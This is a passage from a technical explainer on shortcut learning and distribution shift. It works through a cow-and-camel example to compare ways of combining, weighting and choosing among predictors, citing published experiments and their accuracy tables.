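P(cow | xᵢ) / P(camel | xᵢ) = [P(cow) / P(camel)] × [P(xᵢ | cow) / P(xᵢ | camel)],

so each ratio is the predictor's own odds divided by the prior odds. Substituting these into the first equation and taking logarithms gives

L = L₁ + … + L_K − (K − 1)L₀,

where Lᵢ is the log-odds from predictor i and L₀ is the prior log-odds. Each predictor has already counted the prior once, so adding their log-odds counts it K times. The last term removes the surplus copies.

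The correction can change the answer. Suppose only 20% of the photographs show cows, the outline predictor gives "cow" a probability of 80%, and the ground predictor gives it 10%. Their odds are 4 and 1/9, which multiply to 4/9. Dividing by the prior odds of 1/4 gives 16/9, a probability of 64%. Without the correction, it would be 31%. The outline is the stronger evidence because it raised the probability from 20% to 80%, while the ground only lowered it from 20% to 10%.

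### One photograph under three rules

Now suppose cows and camels are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 and the correction has no effect. The two predictors give the same outputs as before, and the animal is in fact a cow.

| Rule | Calculation | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Add log-odds | Odds of 4 × 1/9 = 4/9 | 0.31 |
| Average the probabilities | (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.45 |
| Follow the most confident predictor | 0.9 for "camel" beats 0.8 for "cow" | 0.10 |

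All three rules give "camel". The first is also called the product rule, because it amounts to multiplying the probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to add up to 1.

These rules agree because, with two predictors, two labels and equal priors, each gives the answer "cow" exactly when p₁ + p₂ > 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the predictors assign to "cow". For the product rule, the condition p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1. Switching between the rules changes the confidence of the combined answer but never the answer. When the predictors disagree, the combined answer is that of the more confident one, and a shortcut predictor is often very confident because its feature worked so well in training.

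If the predictors' probabilities are accurate on the training distribution and the feature classes are independent, the product rule is correct there, and 31% of the training photographs with these two outputs show cows. The error on the beach comes from the ground predictor's 0.1, which is no longer accurate. If the ground carries no information there, its probability should be 0.5, and the product rule would then give 0.8. No fixed formula can make that change from the two outputs alone, because they are the same whether the photograph shows a desert or a beach.

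### Counting one background three times

The product rule has a further weakness when the feature classes overlap. Suppose the outline predictor is now 99% confident in "cow", but three other predictors, nominally for colour, texture and low frequencies, have all learned to detect the sand and each give "cow" a probability of 0.1.

| Predictors | Product rule | Average | Most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
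| Outline and one ground predictor | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Outline and three ground predictors | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

The sand is the same piece of evidence in both rows, so the right probability is 0.92 in both. The product rule multiplies by 1/9 three times instead of once, which changes its answer to "camel". Averaging changes its answer too. Only the maximum-confidence rule is unaffected by copies, but it ignores every predictor except one, so a single overconfident predictor can decide the result.

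A designer who knew that the three predictors were copies could multiply each one's log-odds by one third. The designer could learn this from the predictors' errors on held-out photographs rather than from the names of the feature classes, because all three would be wrong on the same photographs.

### A vote of three

Some predictors output only a label. If such a predictor is right with probability a for either label, its vote for "cow" adds log(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds, and its vote for "camel" subtracts the same amount. The best way to combine independent votes is therefore to weight each by log(a/(1 − a)) and add them up.

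If a shortcut predictor is 90% accurate in training and two others are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, the shortcut gets a weight of log 9 = 2.20 and the others get log 4 = 1.39 each. Since 1.39 + 1.39 is more than 2.20, the two others can overrule the shortcut when they agree, so the weighted vote is the same as a simple majority vote.

If the shortcut predictor is right, the majority is right unless both of the others are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. If the shortcut predictor is wrong, both of the others have to be right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. When the shortcut predictor's accuracy is q, the accuracy of the vote is therefore

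0.96q + 0.64(1 − q) = 0.64 + 0.32q.

| Shortcut predictor's accuracy | Weighted vote | Either of the others alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 92.8% | 80% |
| 50%, no better than chance | 80% | 80% |
| 10%, reversed | 67.2% | 80% |

The vote makes the failure much less severe, scoring 67.2% when the shortcut predictor scores 10%. But it beats a single core predictor only when the shortcut works better than chance.

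The protection also fails if the shortcut is too accurate in training. At 95% accuracy its weight would be log 19 = 2.94, more than the other two combined, and the optimal vote would follow the shortcut every time. In the cow and camel photographs, the ground rule is 95% accurate and the outline rule is 90% accurate, so a third independent predictor would need to be more than 68% accurate for it and the outline rule to outvote the ground rule.

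With only two yes-or-no predictors, an optimal weighted vote can't improve on the stronger one. When they agree, the vote gives their shared answer, and when they disagree, it gives the stronger predictor's answer because that predictor has the larger weight. Combining two predictors can help only if they output degrees of confidence, if there are more than two labels, or if someone uses their disagreement as a warning.

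### Learning the weights

Developers can fit the weights to data instead of calculating them from a formula. In stacking, they train the predictors on one part of the labelled data and choose the weights that work best on another part. Using separate data avoids giving too much weight to predictors that have merely memorised their training examples. Fitting the weights can also reduce double counting by giving less weight to predictors that repeat each other.

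Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity for Visual Pre-Training*, used a form of stacking to adapt a set of image networks to new tasks. Their networks differed in how much their representations changed when a picture was, for instance, rotated or recoloured. Recognising an object benefits from ignoring such changes, but estimating its pose requires sensitivity to them, so different tasks need different networks. The researchers trained a linear predictor hᵢ on each network's representation and chose the weights wᵢ to minimise the average of

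‖Σ wᵢhᵢ(x) − y‖²

over held-out examples of the new task. They argue that this works better than joining the representations end to end or averaging the predictions equally. They also prove a bound on the combined predictor's error for new examples of the same task.

That guarantee does not extend to shifted data. If the held-out photographs come from the same pastures and deserts as the training photographs, the ground predictor is the best on them, and a larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of its advantage. In the vote of three, the correct weight for the shortcut is 2.20 in training, 0 when the shortcut becomes random and −2.20 when it reverses. Data that resemble the training set can reveal only the first value, so finding the others requires labeled data from the conditions where the predictors will be used.

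Squared error can make matters worse. Suppose we code the three votes and the label as +1 or −1 and fit the weights by least squares, with unlimited held-out data from the training distribution. If s is the shortcut's weight and a is the weight of each of the others, the best values satisfy

s + 0.96a = 0.8 and 0.48s + 1.36a = 0.6,

which gives s = 0.57 and a = 0.24. The two core predictors together have a weight of only 0.48, so they can never overrule the shortcut. The stacked vote is 90% accurate in training, 50% when the shortcut becomes random and 10% when it reverses. Fitting the weights with cross-entropy would recover the log-odds weights and the better results in the table above. The example uses bare votes, and predictors that output probabilities would get different weights, but it shows that a reasonable-looking way of fitting can remove the protection that the other predictors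 offer.

### A gate can learn the shortcut too

Stacking gives each predictor the same weight for every input. Gating lets the weights vary. A further network, the gate or router, examines the input x and assigns each predictor a weight πₖ(x), and the combined prediction is

p(y | x) = Σ πₖ(x) pₖ(y | x), with weights that add up to 1.

A gate is appealing because predictors have different strengths. It could learn to rely on the ground predictor at dusk and the outline predictor in daylight. But it learns from the same training photographs as the predictors. In training photographs with sand, the ground predictor's answer, "camel", is right 95% of the time and the outline predictor's answer only 90%, so a gate that detects sand can lower its training error by choosing the ground predictor. On the beach, the sand then misleads both the gate, which chooses the ground predictor, and the ground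 predictor, which answers "camel".

*Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a small experiment on combining experts whose reliability changes. Four artificial experts estimated a number with different amounts of noise, and halfway through, an accurate one and a noisy one swapped noise levels. A standard gate, which chose experts from the input alone, ended with a loss of 0.154. Another gate also used a running average of each expert's recent errors to adjust the weights. It detected the swap within 20 steps and ended with a loss of 0.073. To measure those errors, however, the gate had to keep receiving the correct answers, which an app that names animals in photos seldom receives.

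### Preparing for the worst predictor

In *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) train a gate but discard its weights when they make predictions. Their sentence-pair classifier has one shared language encoder, BERT, with 10 or 15 small expert classifiers on top. During training, the gate gives each expert k a weight πₖ(x) for each example x, and a penalty discourages it from giving different examples similar weights. For two examples x and x′, the penalty grows with the overlap Σ πₖ(x)πₖ(x′), which is 1 if the gate puts all the weight for both on the same expert and 0 if they share no expert. They hope this leads different experts to learn different features.

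For testing, the researchers replaced the gate's weights in two ways. One was a plain average of the experts. The other was a pessimistic rule, which gives each label the lowest probability that any expert assigns to it and picks the label whose lowest probability is highest:

answer = the label y with the largest value of minₖ pₖ(y | x).

The rule comes from treating the right weights as unknown and minimising the error under the worst possible choice of weights. In the earlier example of a brown dog on grass, one network gave dog, cow and camel probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the other gave 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The lowest probabilities for each class are 0.4, 0 and 0, so the rule correctly picks "dog", while following the most confident network would give "cow" or "camel".

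With two labels, the pessimistic rule loses this advantage. The lowest probability for "camel" is 1 minus the highest probability for "cow", so the rule always picks the label favoured by the most confident predictor. For the cow on sand, the lowest probabilities are 0.1 for "cow" and 0.2 for "camel", so the rule picks "camel". It gets this wrong because it still allows for the possibility that the shortcut predictor is the one to trust.

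Honda and colleagues tested BERT on three tasks in which it tends to use a shortcut. In MNLI, BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP, whether two questions have the same meaning. In both, it tends to rely on how many words the two texts share. The shifted tests, HANS and PAWS, contain pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning, such as "a puppy is sleeping on a chair" and "a chair is on a puppy". In FEVER, BERT checks a claim against evidence, but phrases such as "did not" hint at the answer even without the evidence. The researchers chose all their settings without using shifted data.

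| Accuracy | MNLI, ordinary | HANS, shifted | QQP, ordinary | PAWS, shifted | FEVER, ordinary | FEVER, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 84.4% | 55.2% | 91.5% | 36.7% | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Experts, learned gate | 84.4% | 59.4% | 91.4% | 34.9% | 87.0% | 58.9% |
| Experts, plain average | 83.0% | 63.6% | 89.1% | 47.0% | 87.6% | 62.2% |
| Experts, pessimistic rule | 81.0% | 67.2% | 83.8% | 55.7% | 85.3% | 61.8% |

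On all three shifted tests, ignoring the learned gate worked better than using it. The gate's behaviour on HANS and PAWS suggests why. It gave most of the weight to one or a few experts, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise pairs with many shared words and always send them to the same experts. This is good evidence that a gate can introduce a shortcut into the combination, although the experiment did not establish exactly which feature the gate used.

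The pessimistic rule's gains need more caution. PAWS has two labels, so random guessing would score 50%. A system that scores 35% is following a misleading cue, and switching to random guessing would raise its accuracy by 15 points. The rule's 55.7% varied by 8.5 points between runs, so it isn't clearly better than random guessing. The 67.2% on HANS is more convincing because it varied by less than 5 points. On ordinary data, the rule lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for MNLI and 7.6 for QQP.

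The rule also depended on the experts being different from one another. Its accuracy on HANS was 60.7% without the penalty on the gate. With a stronger encoder, DeBERTaV3-large, the rule raised accuracy on HANS from 66.3% to 74.4%, while plain averaging lowered it to 60.8%, so averaging is not always a safe default.

Honda and colleagues suggest using the pessimistic rule only when the data seem to have shifted. The overlap in the gate's choices might signal a shift, because it can be measured without labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rose from 0.02 on ordinary MNLI pairs to 0.63 on HANS. But on FEVER it fell from 0.14 to about 0.08 on the shifted data, so a developer would not know in advance whether to watch for a rise or a fall.

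### When misleading cues cancel out

None of these rules identifies the shortcut. An average can still do well if it contains many shortcuts that fail in different ways, because their errors can cancel, as the two networks' errors did in the dog example. Lin and colleagues worked out how large this effect can be.

Their model has three labels, and each network adds up its features as equal votes. One network has two core features and three shortcuts. If all three shortcuts point to the same wrong label, they outvote the core features by 3 to 2. A second network has two other core features and three other shortcuts. Averaging the networks gives the correct label four votes from core features, so a wrong label needs at least five of the six shortcuts to win outright. In simulations where each shortcut had a 90% chance of being replaced by a random one, accuracy was 87% for each network and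 97% for the average.

The calculation assumes that the shortcuts fail independently. Lin and colleagues compared this with the opposite case by adding 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits. In one dataset, each patch had its own colour code for the digit. In the other, all 32 patches had the same colour, so they formed a single shortcut. In the test pictures below, each shortcut had an 80% chance of taking a random colour. The networks differed only in their seed.

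| Networks averaged | 32 different shortcuts | One shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

With one shortcut, sixteen networks did no better than one. They scored almost exactly 28%, which is what a classifier that used only the colour would score. It would be right on the 20% of pictures where the colour had not changed and on a tenth of the rest.

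The ensemble's gain in the other column came from using more of the patches, and doesn't mean that the networks escaped their shortcuts. In a typical test picture, about nine of the 32 patches still indicated the right digit, and between two and three indicated each wrong one. A classifier that counted all the patches would almost always be right without looking at the digit's shape. Lin and colleagues conclude that collecting diverse shortcuts can be easier than finding core features, which is plausible when a shift breaks many small cues separately. Collecting shortcuts offers little help with a beach, where one large cue fails and the predictors that depend on it fail together.

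In their theory, the average could also be worse than one network alone when that network had learned five core features and the other none.

### Averaging the networks themselves

All the rules so far combine outputs. Developers can also average the parameters of several networks into one, which takes no more computation to run than a single member. This usually works only for fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points often gives results close to guessing. Developers can't average the parameters of a BagNet and a network that receives edge maps, so they have to combine specialised predictors with different designs through their outputs.

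Weight averaging often beats output averaging on shifted data, and Lin and colleagues offer an explanation. In their model, a network first selects features and then weights them. Weight averaging doubles a shared feature's contribution at both steps, so the feature counts four times as much as one that only a single network uses. With output averaging, it counts twice as much. In a simulation where the networks shared four core features and one shortcut, weight averaging gave 99.9% accuracy and output averaging gave 98.9%. The same arithmetic would amplify a shortcut that both networks had learned.

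An overconfident model can also distort the combination. Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. On one set of difficult photographs, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time but its average confidence was over 70%, so it dominated the average even when it was wrong. Adjusting its confidence on ordinary ImageNet pictures did not correct its overconfidence on pictures from a different distribution. Fine-tuning with methods that discourage overconfidence worked better.

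| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted versions, average |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Weights averaged | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Weights averaged, overconfidence reduced | 81.6% | 64.9% |

The last improvement came mainly from balancing the two models' influence. Just dividing the overconfident model's weights by a constant before averaging gave almost the same result.

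Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why such gains disappear when a shortcut reverses. For M networks produced by the same training procedure, the expected squared error of their average prediction is

bias² + (1/M) × variance + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance.

The bias is the difference between the correct value and the mean prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that mean, and the covariance measures how much the predictions of different runs vary together. Weight averaging adds a further term, which stays small if the networks' parameters are close to each other.

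Suppose the correct value for a cow on sand is 1, and networks trained on the usual photographs predict 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2. One network has an expected squared error of 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85. Averaging ten networks with independent deviations reduces this only to 0.814. For a cow on grass in fog, the networks might predict 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected squared error of one network is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.049.

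Ramé and colleagues prove that a changed link between features and labels adds to the bias. They also prove, assuming very wide networks, that an unfamiliar appearance mainly adds to the variance. Their experiments follow the same pattern. They trained 20 networks from a shared starting point with slightly different settings, and tested them on household objects in unfamiliar visual styles and on the coloured digits whose colours indicate the wrong label in 90% of test pictures.

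| Test | One network | 20 networks, outputs averaged | 20 networks, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects, new style | 67.4% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 10.3% | 9.9% | 10.6% |

This fits with the coloured patches. Averaging reduces the errors when different runs rely on different patches, because those errors are part of the variance. If every run relies on the same colour, the error is bias, and adding more networks does not remove it.

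Combining specialised predictors can change the bias, because they are not repeated runs of one procedure. For the cow on sand, the ground predictor outputs 0.1 (squared error 0.81), the outline predictor outputs 0.8 (squared error 0.04), and their average is 0.45 (squared error 0.30). The average is much closer to the truth than the ground predictor's output but still gives the wrong label, and training more copies of both predictors would not change that.

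## Which predictor should be believed when they disagree?

A combining rule produces one answer from conflicting outputs, but it does not establish which predictor is right. The alternative is to keep one predictor and discard the others. For the cow on the beach, that means keeping the predictor that uses the outline and discarding the one that uses the ground, but the training photographs may give no reason to prefer the outline predictor.

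### Two rows out of four

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. Shape and background can combine in four ways, but the training data cover only two.

| Shape | Background | In the training data? | Shape rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | Yes | cow | cow |
| Camel | Sand | Yes | camel | camel |
| Cow | Sand | No | cow | camel |
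| Camel | Grass | No | camel | cow |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, as do two others: "cow if either the shape or the background suggests one" and "cow only if both do". A million more photographs of the same kind would leave the last two rows empty. Under Bayes' rule, training doesn't change the odds between any two of these four rules, because each assigns probability 1 to the training labels.

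*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of underspecification in systems for images, medical scans, language and health records. Copies of a model that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, had equal held-out accuracy but behaved differently on tests designed to resemble real use.

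They distinguish this from structural conflict, where the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the shortcut. In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, for example, the ground predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and the outline 90%. Held-out accuracy would therefore favour the wrong predictor for the photographs, whereas it favours neither predictor in the four-row table.

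Unlabelled beach photographs don't settle which predictor to believe, because nobody has marked which ones show cows. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the training distribution completely and have unlimited unlabelled data from the new one, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new distribution only if our assumptions about the shift determine how likely each label is for each input.

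Suppose a classifier answers "camel" whenever it detects a hump. Half of the training photographs show camels and half show cows. It detects a hump in 90% of the camels and, mistakenly, in 30% of the cows, so it is 80% accurate and detects humps in 60% of the photographs. In a new collection, it detects humps in 75% of the photographs. If camels have become more common and nothing else has changed, its accuracy is now 85%. If instead photographs with a detected hump are as likely to show camels as before, and so are photographs without one, its accuracy is 78%. The classifier's outputs on the unlabelled photographs are the same in both cases.

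### Asking about the photographs in dispute

A few labels from the conditions of use can supply the missing information. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built this into DivDis as a second stage, after the disagreement training. For each unlabelled photograph x, they calculate how far the predictors' outputs are from one another:

Σ_(i≠j) |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|.

A person labels the m photographs with the highest totals, and the developer keeps the predictor that is right about most of them. The default is two predictors and m = 16. On the pictures of digits with cars and trucks, one label was enough to pick the better predictor. With randomly chosen pictures, the researchers needed about 32 labels.

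They also removed every exception from the training data of three standard datasets, so that the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Task and shortcut | Guessing | Ordinary network | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 50% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, lipstick as a cue for an open mouth | 50% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI, "no" or "never" as a cue for contradiction | 33% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

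This comparison favours DivDis because the ordinary network had neither the unlabelled pictures nor the extra labels. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels also beat two methods that used 128. One method added the labels to the training set, and the other used the labels to retrain a network's last layer.

Selection can't make up for every candidate predictor being poor. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection stage to two ordinary networks on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 34.8% for the plain ensemble. Both networks had presumably learned to rely on the background, so neither was a good choice.

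The gain was also much smaller for a naturally occurring shortcut. In chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, and a network can learn to detect the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 71.7% to 73.7%.

### How many labels does it take?

If two predictors give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right each time. If one is always right, a single correct label identifies it. In practice, the better predictor makes mistakes and so does the person labelling. Let q be the probability that a label favours the better predictor. After an odd number of labels n, the majority favours it with probability

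Σ_(k>n/2) C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of n.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general result for labels on randomly chosen inputs. With N predictors and a gap of Δ between the accuracies of the best two,

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ. For two predictors that always disagree, Δ = 2q − 1. The table shows the labels needed for a 99% chance of choosing correctly.

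| q | Labels needed | Labels by the general formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 34 |
| 0.6 | about 130 | 300 |

The formula requires more labels because it has to cover any set of predictors, but in both columns the number of labels needed rises quickly with noise. Real predictors also agree on many inputs, and labels for those inputs don't help to choose between them. If two predictors disagree on 5% of photographs, we would have to label 90 at random for a 99% chance of including at least one disagreement.

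Labels collected under conditions unlike those in use can make the choice between predictors worse. Suppose the outline predictor is right 90% of the time on any ground, and half of the animals in use stand on their usual ground. Then only the outline predictor is right on 45% of the photographs, and only the ground predictor on 5%. A label on a disputed photograph favours the outline predictor with probability 0.9, so five labels are enough to choose between them. In the original training mix, only the outline predictor is right on 4.5% of the photographs and only the ground predictor on 9.5%, so labels on disputed photographs favour the ground predictor about two to one.

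A choice between predictors may not carry over to other conditions. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained sets of classifiers on tumour images and found that the best one for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. However, a small number of labels from the hospital in question worked well for choosing a classifier. Accuracy on a sample of 1% of its images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

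Often there are many candidates, perhaps downloaded from a public collection. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) developed CODA to choose among them in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*. CODA adds up the candidates' probabilities to get a provisional label for each input, and rates each candidate by how well it matches these labels. It then repeatedly selects the input whose true label is expected to most reduce uncertainty about which candidate is best, obtains that label, and updates the ratings. It found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels in more than half of 26 tasks, and fewer than 100 labels in more than 80% of them.

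CODA was much worse than random labelling on two tasks, both with classes of very unequal size. In one, after about 70 labels, it chose a model that gave the same answer to every input. Shortcuts could cause a different problem. If most candidates rely on the ground, the provisional labels will reflect that, and an outline predictor will start with a poor rating that true labels will have to correct.

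### Choosing without new labels

A person who knows what the labels should mean can sometimes choose between predictors without any shifted data. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that most affected each predictor's output. On a picture of a digit above a car, one predictor's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the car, so one training picture was enough to choose between them. This takes an informed person a few minutes. The method assumes that the heat map is accurate and that the features are in different parts of the picture. A map centred on a cow would not show whether the predictor uses the cow's outline or the colour of its coat.

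A contrastive test, one of the types that D'Amour and colleagues describe, changes one property of an input and checks whether the predictor's answer changes. For example, a developer could paste a cow onto sand and would already know the right label, but someone must first suspect that the predictor relies on the background.

Knowing where the data came from can also help. Suppose the ground predictor is right 99% of the time in one country and 91% in another, while the outline predictor is right 90% of the time in both. The ground predictor is more accurate on average, but the outline predictor's stability is a reason to believe it instead. This comparison only works if developers recorded the source of each photograph and the shortcut varies between sources. If all the cows stood on grass in both countries, both predictors would look stable.

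It is unclear how many sources are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires a number of sources proportional to the number of parameters in the representation, although two were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that two sources can identify the stable feature in a simple case where the practical version of Arjovsky and colleagues' method still fails. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in a linear model with too few sources, a predictor can use unstable features yet look stable across every source and have lower error than the truly stable predictor.

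The easiest information to apply is a prior belief, such as "shape matters more than texture" or "distrust the simplest rule". But the belief can be wrong for the task, as a preference for shape would be for satellite images. Teney and colleagues warn that such rules depend on the task and can't remove the need for outside information.

Several methods try to choose using only unlabelled data from the conditions of use. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that imitate physical simulations, uses importance weighting, which estimates the error in use as

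average over training inputs of β(x) × loss, where β(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x).

The weight β(x) is large for inputs that are more common in use than in training. The method assumes that the same input has the same label probabilities in both. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, 25 showed cows on sand and 25 showed camels on grass. If all four combinations are equally common in use, each exception gets a weight of 10 and each ordinary photograph a weight of 0.53. The ground predictor's estimated accuracy falls to 50%, while the outline predictor's stays at 90%, so the method correctly chooses the outline predictor.

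Weighting fails, however, when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, because no weight can make up for missing examples. Estimating β(x) can also bring the shortcut back. Half of the photographs show sand both in training and in use, so an estimator based only on the ground would detect no shift. It would give every photograph a weight of 1, and the method would then favor the ground predictor.

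Garg and colleagues use confidence instead. On held-out training data, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new inputs above that threshold is then their estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data. Across many kinds of shift, this was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. But a ground predictor would probably be as confident on a beach as in a desert, so the method could estimate its accuracy at about 95% when it was wrong about every cow. Kay and colleagues cite several studies in which scores from label-free methods had little or even negative correlation with actual accuracy.

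### How published results choose the winner

Many experiments on diverse predictors skip this problem by reporting whichever predictor did best on the test data, which is called oracle selection. Benoit and colleagues, for example, assumed a perfect choice. Teney and colleagues allow a fairer comparison in their 2021 experiments with the gradient penalty, because they also report results for the average network and the ensemble. The table covers their results on photographs of activities and on PACS, which contains objects in unfamiliar visual styles. Each row describes 64 networks.

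| Networks | Average network | All outputs combined | Best on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, seeds only | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Activities, with the penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS, seeds only | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, with the penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

On PACS, an average network with the penalty beat an average ordinary network by only 0.9 points. The best network with the penalty beat the average ordinary network by 2.2 points, but picking the best one requires labels from the test style. On the activities, the penalty improved the ensemble by 3.0 points without any selection, more than it improved the best network.

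Picking the best of 64 networks also favours those that were lucky on the test set. To check, the researchers took the network that did best on the PACS paintings and tested it on another collection of photographs. It scored 79.7 out of 100 with the penalty and 74.6 without it, so the advantage was not just luck on one test set. Identifying the best network could still take many labels. Lee and colleagues' formula gives about 26,000 labels for 99% reliability with 64 candidates and a gap of 2.7 points (the difference between the best and the average network on the activities). That formula is loose, and choosing wrongly between such similar networks would lower the score only slightly.

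Teney and colleagues defend oracle selection as a measure of what a perfect selection method could achieve. They add that researchers who publish a single model have probably looked at test results along the way too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, is stricter: it calls a method incomplete without a way to choose its settings, and asks researchers to label oracle results as such. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains on the coloured digits disappear when researchers don't use the test condition for selection.

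Later work has not settled on a practice. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) says the gain from oracle selection may come from leaked test information, and recommends testing under several conditions to reduce the leakage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. When no group labels exist, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses accuracy on the worst class instead. Worst-class accuracy would not help with the 1,000 photographs, because the ground rule is more accurate than the outline rule for both cows and camels.

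*Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own models without labels but compares them with rival methods' best results, which are selected using labels. It still reports an average gain of 12.4% on wildlife camera images. This is encouraging, but the method also adapts its models to the new camera locations, so the gain doesn't show that its selection rule would detect a shortcut.

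In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods with little data and with the shortcut also present in the validation set. They found that the validation set contained too few exceptions to the shortcut to choose models or settings reliably. If a validation set has only five cows on sand, for instance, one changed answer moves that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

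### Declining to answer

A system can also give no answer when its predictors disagree, or pass the photograph to a person. The table shows how this works for the outline and ground predictors, assuming that the outline predictor is again right 90% of the time on any ground and that the system answers only when the two agree.

| Animals on their usual ground | Photographs answered | Accuracy on those |
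|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 86% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| None | 10% | 0% |

The rule works very well on the training distribution. When the ground becomes uninformative, the system declines half of the photographs and is no more accurate on the rest than the outline predictor would be on all of them. When every animal is on the wrong ground, the two predictors agree only when both are wrong. The share of declined photographs is still useful, because it rises from 14% to 50% to 90% across these three cases and can be measured without labels. If a person labels some of the declined photographs, those labels can show which predictor to keep.

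Experiments on abstaining when models disagree have had mixed results. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) used a classifier to choose which possible enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity, to test in the laboratory. Skipping the 20% of tests on which plausible models disagreed most raised the success rate by 10.7% compared with skipping those with the least confident predictions. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) studied models that predict a number and a range around it. On 18 of 20 datasets, abstaining when five models disagreed about the number did worse than abstaining when the range was wide. Neither experiment used predictors confined to different feature classes, so both are only indirect evidence about the proposal.

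Disagreement cannot reveal a shortcut that all the predictors share. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that several models can agree and all be wrong. If the outline, texture and colour predictors have all learned to detect sand, they will all predict "camel" for an animal on a beach. The system will then not decline to answer, and a method that requests labels only where predictors disagree will request none. Labelling a few random photographs from the conditions of use guards against this. If the shared shortcut misleads the predictors on half of such photographs, labelling five gives a 97% chance of finding at least one error. The developer would still need to train a better predictor.

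## Does a combination do better than repairing one network?

A developer can train one network and repair it instead of training several predictors. When the network is pretrained and a few hundred labelled pictures are available in which the shortcut fails, repair takes less compute and is better supported by evidence. The case for separate predictors is stronger when the network never learned the core feature, because repair mostly relies on features the network already has.

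### Replacing the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples in which every group was equally common. For cows and camels, that set would contain as many cows on sand as cows on grass. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so the new layer was a linear probe used to make the network's predictions.

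The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column shows results for Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary network | New last layer | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, sex | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
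| MultiNLI, words such as "no" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments, mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

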